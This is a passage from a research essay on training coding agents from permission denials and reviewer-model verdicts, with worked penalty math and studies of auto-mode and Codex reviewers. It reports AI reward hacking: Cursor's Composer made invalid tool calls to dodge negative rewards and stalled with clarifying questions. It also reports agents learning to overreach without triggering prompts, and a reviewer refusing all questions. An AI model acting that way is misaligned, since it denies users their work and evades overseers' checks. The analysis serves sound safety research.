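Indifference would not be enough for permission prompts either. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already specified the right reward, so an interruption provides no information about the task. In the branch cleanup, the reward is wrong because it rewards deleting a branch that the programmer wants to keep, and the denial is evidence of that error. An agent that ignored denials would keep requesting the deletion as long as the deletion was rewarded. The developer wants the model to learn from the refusal that the deletion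 was out of scope, without also learning to avoid the prompt.

Training a coding agent will probably make it adapt to permission prompts. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action according to the reward the attempt earned. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method of this kind has an easy fix.

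Whether a model learns to avoid the prompt depends on what the trace records as well as on the training method. A trace stores the deletion the agent requested, with the refusal as its result. Langlois and Everitt point out that when a learner receives the requested action instead of the one that ran, the intervention becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. A developer could store "did nothing" in place of the request, but the model would then learn nothing about the deletion.

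### What a penalty on denials can and can't do

Suppose the agent can finish the cleanup with an out-of-scope action that brings up a prompt. It earns 1 if the user allows the action and loses *L* if the user denies it. The denial probability is 0.136, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. A route that stays in scope does less of the cleanup and earns 0.7. The prompted action is worth, on average,

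0.864 · 1 − 0.136 · *L*.

This falls below 0.7 when *L* exceeds 0.164/0.136, or about 1.21. If there is also a third route that is equally out of scope but brings up no prompt, nobody can deny it, so the penalty never applies.

| Route | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.21 | *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope, with a prompt | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| In scope | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
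| Out of scope, no prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unprompted route has the highest value in every column. It beats the prompted one even without a penalty, because the agent already loses the reward for finishing when it is denied. Raising *L* to 1.21 widens the gap from 0.14 to 0.30. So a penalty can make the in-scope route better than the prompted overreach, but not the best of the three.

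The threshold also rises as the user becomes less attentive. A penalty of about 0.76 is enough at the 17% denial rate that Anthropic measured early in a session, but it has to exceed 5 at the 5% rate after 50 or more prompts. A developer who sets one penalty for whole sessions would therefore get it wrong for much of each session. Theoretical models often give each action a fixed chance of intervention, but *Q-OIL* (2026), which collected interventions from real people, models the decision to step in as depending on how the task has progressed over time.

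Pronovost and colleagues describe the problem in general terms by asking how much the behaviours that draw the fewest interventions differ in the reward the person cares about. If they differ little, avoiding interventions is a good guide to the task. Here, the in-scope cleanup, the unprompted overreach and doing nothing all draw no denials, but the programmer would value them very differently.

Their remedy of keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the model originally takes the prompted out-of-scope route 60% of the time, the in-scope route 30% and the unprompted out-of-scope route 10%. If training on denials alone eliminates the first route, the other two keep their 3-to-1 ratio and rise to 75% and 25%. Total overreach falls from 70% to 25%, but unprompted overreach more than doubles. A developer who looked only at the denial rate would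 miss that increase, because the denial rate would drop to zero. A reward for finishing the task would push the unprompted share higher still.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models trained on chess, describes a finite penalty as a soft constraint that becomes an absolute prohibition only as the penalty goes to infinity. But in that study, every move off a list of permitted moves incurs the penalty. Permission prompts cover only some out-of-scope actions, so the rest incur no penalty, however large *L* is.

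The same difference limits what one can infer from robotics, where penalties have worked well. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared four ways to record a step in which a safety system replaced the agent's action. They recorded the action the agent proposed, the proposed action with a penalty, the safe action that ran, or both the penalized action and the safe one. In a simulated quadrotor, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over five learning algorithms. But the safety system checked every action and never passed an unsafe one, so the agent had no way to take an unsafe action unchecked. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty could fail altogether in other environments if the agent finds a way to exploit the reward.

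To make the in-scope route best, the developer has to penalise overreach whether or not it caused a prompt. Suppose a program inspects the finished work, catches a fraction *w* of unprompted overreach and subtracts *M* from the reward each time. The unprompted route then earns 1 − *wM* on average, which is less than the in-scope route's 0.7 when *wM* exceeds 0.3. A check that catches half of these actions needs a penalty above 0.6. In the simulated branch task, the program that looks for `release-1.4` at the end is a check of this kind.

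### What Cursor's model learned from live users

Cursor's live training, which Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, has produced real examples of a model exploiting gaps in its reward. Software in the editor records users' reactions to the current version of the Composer model as signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns them into rewards and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

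With a five-hour cycle, the feedback comes from a version of the model close to the one Cursor is updating. Older feedback would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. When Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, latency fell by 10.3%, and users kept slightly more of the model's edits and sent slightly fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

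The first failure arose because Cursor originally discarded examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Training lowers the probability of the actions in a failed attempt, but a discarded attempt leaves all probabilities unchanged. On tasks where the model usually fails, actions that cause an attempt to be discarded therefore become more likely relative to other actions.

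Many denials have nothing to do with scope, but discarding every attempt that contains a denial would also remove the ones that do. In the worked example, the only remaining attempts at the prompted out-of-scope action would be those the user allowed. The action's average value would rise from 0.864 to 1, and the model would learn nothing from the denials. On hard tasks the effect could be worse. The model could learn to seek refusals, because making a request the user was likely to refuse would protect the attempt from a bad score, much as the broken tool calls did. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias.

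In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave it an incentive to stop asking. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

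A penalty for denied calls could have the same effect, because the model can avoid it by asking a question instead of making the call. Asking about `release-1.4` would be the right choice. But the penalty would also give the model a reason to ask about `fix-login`, which the programmer's request almost certainly covered.

### Asking too much or giving up

Users sometimes refuse legitimate requests, so a penalty on denials also makes legitimate work less attractive. Suppose the in-scope route also triggers a prompt, and users deny it 3% of the time. Its value drops from 0.7 to 0.679 − 0.03*L*. The penalty *L* now has to exceed about 1.75 for this route to beat the out-of-scope route that triggers a prompt. Above about 22.6, both routes are worth less than zero, and the model does better by giving up.

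That leaves a wide range of workable penalties when users deny 13.6% of out-of-scope requests. When they deny only 5%, the lower limit on *L* rises to about 13.6. If the reward also gives 0.3 for ending the turn with a question, asking scores higher than in-scope work once *L* exceeds about 12.6. No penalty then makes the in-scope route the best choice, even if we leave out the unprompted route.

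One way to limit the penalty comes from robotics. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the few steps before a person intervenes, most heavily the last one, and stops adding penalties after a set number of interventions in an episode. This keeps the penalties from outweighing the reward for success. But a coding agent trained this way would receive no extra penalty for requests refused after a session reached that number.

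A developer can also make the penalty depend on the case. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that uniform penalties for using tools may also suppress useful tool calls. Its method penalises unnecessary calls mainly on easier questions, and each group of attempts it compares includes some made without tools. In three comparisons with a standard method, it improved average performance by 7% to 10% and reduced tool calls by 18% to 25%. By analogy, a developer could penalise clarifying questions mainly when the user's request already contains the answer.

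*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a search agent for declining to answer. The basic reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly, so answering gives a higher average reward only when *p* is above one half. Training lowers the reward for declining if the agent declines much more often than the estimates justify, and raises it if the agent declines too rarely.

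For permission, *p* could be the chance that an action is in scope. A question about deleting `release-1.4`, with *p* at 0.3, would earn 0.7, while one about `fix-login`, with *p* at 0.95, would earn only 0.05. The adjustment would also counter the kind of drift that Cursor noticed. But the developer needs a good estimate of *p*, which permission records measure poorly. Constructed tasks with a known scope are a more promising source.

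### Would users expose the problem?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a "bug report". Cursor's record partly supports this, since the company found and fixed both failures. New ones can still appear, and Cursor later reported more reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks.

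The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues themselves say. Both of Composer's tricks affected something that Cursor or its users could readily see, such as the number of edits. But an out-of-scope action that triggers no permission prompt may go unnoticed, and if it helps finish the task, the reward goes up. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a complete outcome. A programmer who judges only the outcome of the cleanup sees a tidy list of branches, and may not notice if the agent went out of scope to produce it.

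No published experiment appears to isolate this effect for permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who saw Codex carry on after several refusals, but that doesn't show that training on denials caused it. The clearest demonstration that a learner can get around a block still comes from Saunders and colleagues, whose Road Runner agent found a way to die that the blocking classifier didn't recognise. Langlois and Everitt describe this as an agent learning to defeat a learned filter.

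Among studies of language-model agents, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) comes close. It scores an attempt as *u* − λ*v*, where *u* is 1 if the task succeeded and *v* is the number of violations, meaning calls that an automatic gate would deny. In practice, it uses *u* and *v* to select successful attempts with no violations, and to rank attempts without violations above those with them. Because the gate checks every executed call afterwards, a violation is counted even if nobody saw a prompt.

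The gate is still an imperfect measure of scope. A comparison method that selected attempts only for success kept some with calls the gate would deny, and in 26 of 71 cases the call was a write that the user had requested. The study also sensibly evaluated its models with a security measure that it mostly kept out of training, but that measure records whether an attacker's planted instruction succeeded, not whether the agent exceeded the user's request.

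Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a penalty for denials and one without. They would then count out-of-scope actions on new tasks, separating those that trigger a prompt from those that don't. If the penalty reduced both kinds, the model would have learned something about scope. If it reduced the actions that trigger prompts while the others stayed level or rose, the model would have learned mainly to avoid prompts. The denial rate would fall in either case, so the researchers would need an independent record of what each task allowed.

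## Can a reviewer model supply the missing labels?

A reviewer model could help build such a record, because it compares actions with the user's request even when the user is away. Claude Code and Cursor now use reviewers by default, so models already make many decisions that users used to make. A growing share of the denials in traces therefore comes from a model's judgement of scope.

That share could already be large. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, while OpenAI's reviewer for Codex refuses about 1% of the requests it handles. At those rates, a reviewer that handled six times as many calls as users did would produce two-thirds of all refusals.

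### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Many calls in Claude Code's auto mode never reach the reviewer. As Anthropic described the design in March 2026, the harness first applies the user's rules and lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect those edits through version control. The reviewer gets the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and tasks the agent hands to another agent.

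The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, it rereads the same text in the second stage and reasons in writing before it decides.

Under the reviewer's instructions, the user's request establishes what is authorised, and anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the deletion of `release-1.4`. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server and tried to delete some. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches.

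Anthropic's configuration guide applies the same standard to force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action. If the user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, until the user lifts the limit.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. It doesn't see the agent's prose, which might bias it toward a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic showed it both, it did worse at catching overreach. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

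If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, a reviewer that can't see the results can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. The harness also shortens long conversations to save space, and Anthropic warns that the reviewer loses a limit if this removes the message that stated it. A developer with the full trace could still find the message and correct the label.

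After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, unattended runs ended at that point. Now the agent keeps working in those runs while the blocked action stays blocked, so they can accumulate many denials that no person sees.

### Codex's reviewer

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

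This reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and it sees more than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, it typically reads the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, and it can run its own read-only checks. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic cases of overreach because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of these cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Correctly refusing an action that a user had approved by reflex would lower this approval rate and make the reviewer look worse.

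OpenAI says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. An approval under this policy doesn't show that an action was in scope, because the reviewer may have approved a low-risk action that the user didn't request.

### Accuracy in Anthropic's tests

In Anthropic's March test, auto mode's first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overreach. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52 cases (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%).

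In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer misjudged what the user had consented to, as described earlier. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which doesn't mention force-pushing. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

In the earlier notation for users' answers, the reviewer denies out-of-scope actions at a rate *c* of 0.83 and in-scope ones at a rate *f* of 0.004. A denial therefore multiplies the odds that an action is out of scope by about 200, compared with ten for Yan's participants. If 0.5% of requests are out of scope, about half of the reviewer's denials would be correct scope labels. The earlier estimate for users was 2.3%.

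Those would be very good labels, but the two rates come from different data, and neither measures how the reviewer handles milder overreach or vaguer requests.

Anthropic published newer figures in August, though not for the same test. Besides the experiment in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, it reported on work by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the project it was protecting, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before the change and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. These attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the results are weak evidence of how well the reviewer would catch an agent that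 is merely too helpful.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

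These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the chance of serious unrequested harm in an ordinary session. The rate of flagged harm across all sessions in a mode is that mode's percentage multiplied by the share of its sessions that the pipeline flags, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 divided by 2.4), auto mode would have the higher rate of flagged harm per session. Neither percentage includes harm that the pipeline missed.

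The meaning of the comparison depends on why the pipeline flags a session. If it flags attempts at harmful actions, the percentages roughly measure how often those attempts succeed, which a reviewer should reduce. If it mostly flags unusual commands, the percentages depend on how many harmless but unusual sessions each mode contains.

People also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto describes leaving auto mode for that kind of work. Manual sessions may therefore have had more opportunities for serious damage. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so access to production systems is less likely to explain all of it. But the analysis also relied on a model to decide what users had explicitly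 requested, so it can't independently confirm that models judge scope well.

### Limits that nobody stated

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the limits vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which the reviewer doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. It was about as likely to block an in-scope action as an out-of-scope one, so a denial gave practically no information about whether an action was in scope. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of request.

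*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) investigates why reviewers fail on these tasks. The researchers ran the same 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services and clean up old files and branches through Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The benchmark's answer key lists what the agent may change in each task. The agents proposed 143 actions outside those limits, and the three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of them.

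In 132 of the 143 cases, the broken rule appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer agreed.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which project. They resubmitted the recorded actions to the reviewers without running them. The table shows the results alongside those of the two earlier tests.

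| Reviewer and test | Out-of-scope actions approved | In-scope actions blocked | A denial multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's March test | 17% | 0.4% | about 200 |
| Auto mode, vague requests, checked actions only | 70% | 32% | 0.9 |
| Claude Code, original request | 67% | 42% | 0.8 |
| Codex, original request | 92% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Qwen Code, original request | 80% | 29% | 0.7 |
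| Claude Code, scope stated | 8% | 2% | about 45 |
| Codex, scope stated | 20–26% | 3% | about 25 |
| Qwen Code, scope stated | 20% | 2% | about 40 |

The rows for the original requests come from a repeat run of the reviewers, so they differ slightly from the first run. In the first run, the reviewers did not block in-scope and out-of-scope actions at significantly different rates, so the multipliers below 1 probably don't mean that a denial was evidence that the action was in scope.

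Stating the scope reduced both wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks, although for Codex the drop in wrongful blocks could be chance. If the reviewers had only become more cautious, they would have blocked more legitimate actions as well as more out-of-scope ones. Instead, they were better able to tell the two apart, though they still approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions.

More capable reviewers did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues substituted a stronger model from the same company, the reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code did no better. In Claude Code, the misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage questions, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. It also wrongly blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

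Tool outputs and details such as a file's owner helped the reviewer models only when the limits were explicit. Yang and colleagues gave nine models a common set of instructions for reviewing the actions. Under the original requests, the models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions without this extra information and 59% with it. When the scope was stated, the extra information cut misses from 9% to 1%. For example, a file's owner is useful information only if the reviewer has also been told that colleagues' files are off limits.

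The effect was clearest for job cancellations, where a command often contains only a number. Even with the scope stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see tool outputs and 4% when they could. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see those outputs, which helps protect it against planted instructions but makes it somewhat less accurate here.

A reviewer can also not know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) that `make clean && make` may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the project, reports the effects to a reviewer, and undoes them if the reviewer blocks the command. On tasks where a harmless-looking command hid a destructive tool, 7.8% of runs ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for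 six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

Neither kind of evidence would show whether the programmer in the `release-1.4` case meant to include the server. Caper disables the network, so it would record only an attempt to reach the server, and even seeing the actual deletion would not reveal the programmer's intent. A reviewer can sensibly block the deletion because the request was vague, but a label based on that block would record the reviewer's caution rather than the programmer's actual limit, which isn't in anything the reviewer can read.

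Stating the scope also helped the agents themselves. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the added sentences, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. So on these tasks, one sentence from the user would have prevented the overreach that the reviewer was supposed to catch.

These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key. A real user might forget a limit or state it wrongly. The benchmark also contains unusually vague requests, so the miss rates don't apply to ordinary work.

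### What a developer would gain from the verdicts

Reviewer models' verdicts have some advantages over users' clicks. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran, so a developer wouldn't have to correct for declining attention. Reviewer models also judge actions in overnight runs, which would otherwise have no labels.

The reasons given for denials could help separate those about scope from the rest. Claude Code usually returns only a rule name, but even that is useful. A block for deleting something the user didn't name is probably about scope, while one for sending data to an outside server may have more to do with security. Codex's written rationales can give more detail.

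Codex's reviewer also rates the user's authorisation and the action's risk separately, and the authorisation rating may be a better label than the verdict. In one of the Codex runs with the scope stated, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating but blocked only 62. It approved 16 actions that it had rated low on authorisation and medium on risk, and its rationales for 15 of them mentioned that the action was reversible or had limited effect. A developer who trained on the verdicts would teach the model that those 16 were in scope. The authorisation ratings would label them correctly, but only because the requests stated the limits. Under the original requests, the reviewer rated 74 of the same 84 actions as authorised.

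### The vendor's policy in place of the user's wishes

Some denials reflect rules the user never chose. Anthropic's guide describes "hard deny" rules, which block an action even if the user explicitly asks for it. By default, they cover sending private data to outside destinations. Codex's reviewer can refuse an action again after the user overrides its first refusal, if the policy forbids such overrides. An action the user requested by name is in scope by definition, so labelling these denials "out of scope" would be wrong.

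Policies also change while users' wishes stay the same. In March, Anthropic's default rules blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. According to its current documentation, auto mode allows pushing to any branch of the project, including main, by default. A developer who combined traces from both periods could therefore have opposite labels for the same action and the same request. To interpret a verdict, the developer would need to know which version of the rules produced it.

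An approval can be just as misleading. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health and an engineer at Nuro who both set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Before they added that rule, an approved message would have shown only that Anthropic's defaults permitted it.

A few denials involve no judgement. If a check times out or returns an unreadable answer, Claude Code blocks the action as a precaution. A developer should remove these denials before training, along with other technical failures.

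### Training one model on another's verdicts

A reviewer model is also more likely than a distracted user to repeat a mistake. A user who overlooks one force-push might catch the next, so these errors partly average out over many sessions. If a reviewer model treats "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, it will probably do so in most similar sessions, and collecting more verdicts would only add more copies of the same mistake.

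If 0.5% of a million calls are out of scope, a reviewer with the error rates from Anthropic's March test would correctly deny 4,150 of those 5,000 calls, miss 850, and wrongly deny 3,980 legitimate ones. Suppose that the misses are all of the same few kinds, and that an agent trained on these verdicts stops making every kind of out-of-scope request that the reviewer catches. Overreach would then fall by 83%.

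But the reviewer misses all of the remaining 850 out-of-scope calls, so every call it still denies is legitimate. A second round of training on its verdicts would make the agent avoid more legitimate calls without making it any better at staying in scope. The developer would see the agent and the reviewer agree more often, and could easily mistake this for progress.

The risk grows if the agent and the reviewer are related, because they may misread consent in the same way. In the first runs by Yang and colleagues, each product's agent and reviewer came from the same company, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. Their study didn't test whether this caused any of the misses. A reviewer from another company might reduce shared misreadings, but it couldn't supply a limit the user left out.

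Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly that it trains agents on its reviewer's denials. OpenAI comes fairly close, saying that it built tests from failures it observed in use and took steps to reduce a model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission. One step was to train the model to remember instructions during long runs, but OpenAI doesn't mention using reviewer verdicts as training data in that account.

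The closest published method is probably *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, in which an automatic gate issues the denials instead of a reviewer model. It shows that developers can build such denials into training, but not what would happen if the denials came from a model closely related to the agent.

### Where a person should look

A developer could limit the circularity by having people check some of the verdicts. Users already check some when they override a denial, but they mostly see the actions the reviewer blocked. Their overrides can reveal wrongful blocks but not actions the reviewer should have stopped, so a developer who corrected the reviewer only from overrides would tend to make it more permissive.

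At the rates in the example, a person checking allowed calls at random would have to examine about 1,200 to find one miss, meaning a call that was out of scope. It would be faster to check only the calls that auto mode's first stage flagged and its second stage cleared. The first stage flags 93.4% of overreach and the full process blocks 83%, so the second stage clears about 10% of all overreach. In the example, that comes to about 520 misses among the roughly 81,000 calls the second stage cleared, or one in about 156. Reviewing all 81,000 could find around 60% of all misses.

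Someone would still have to ask the user what they meant, because a hired checker who reads "clean up old branches" can't tell any better than the reviewer model can. The question could be as short as "Did this include branches on the server?" The answer would label the action and could also state a limit that the reviewer can apply for the rest of the session.
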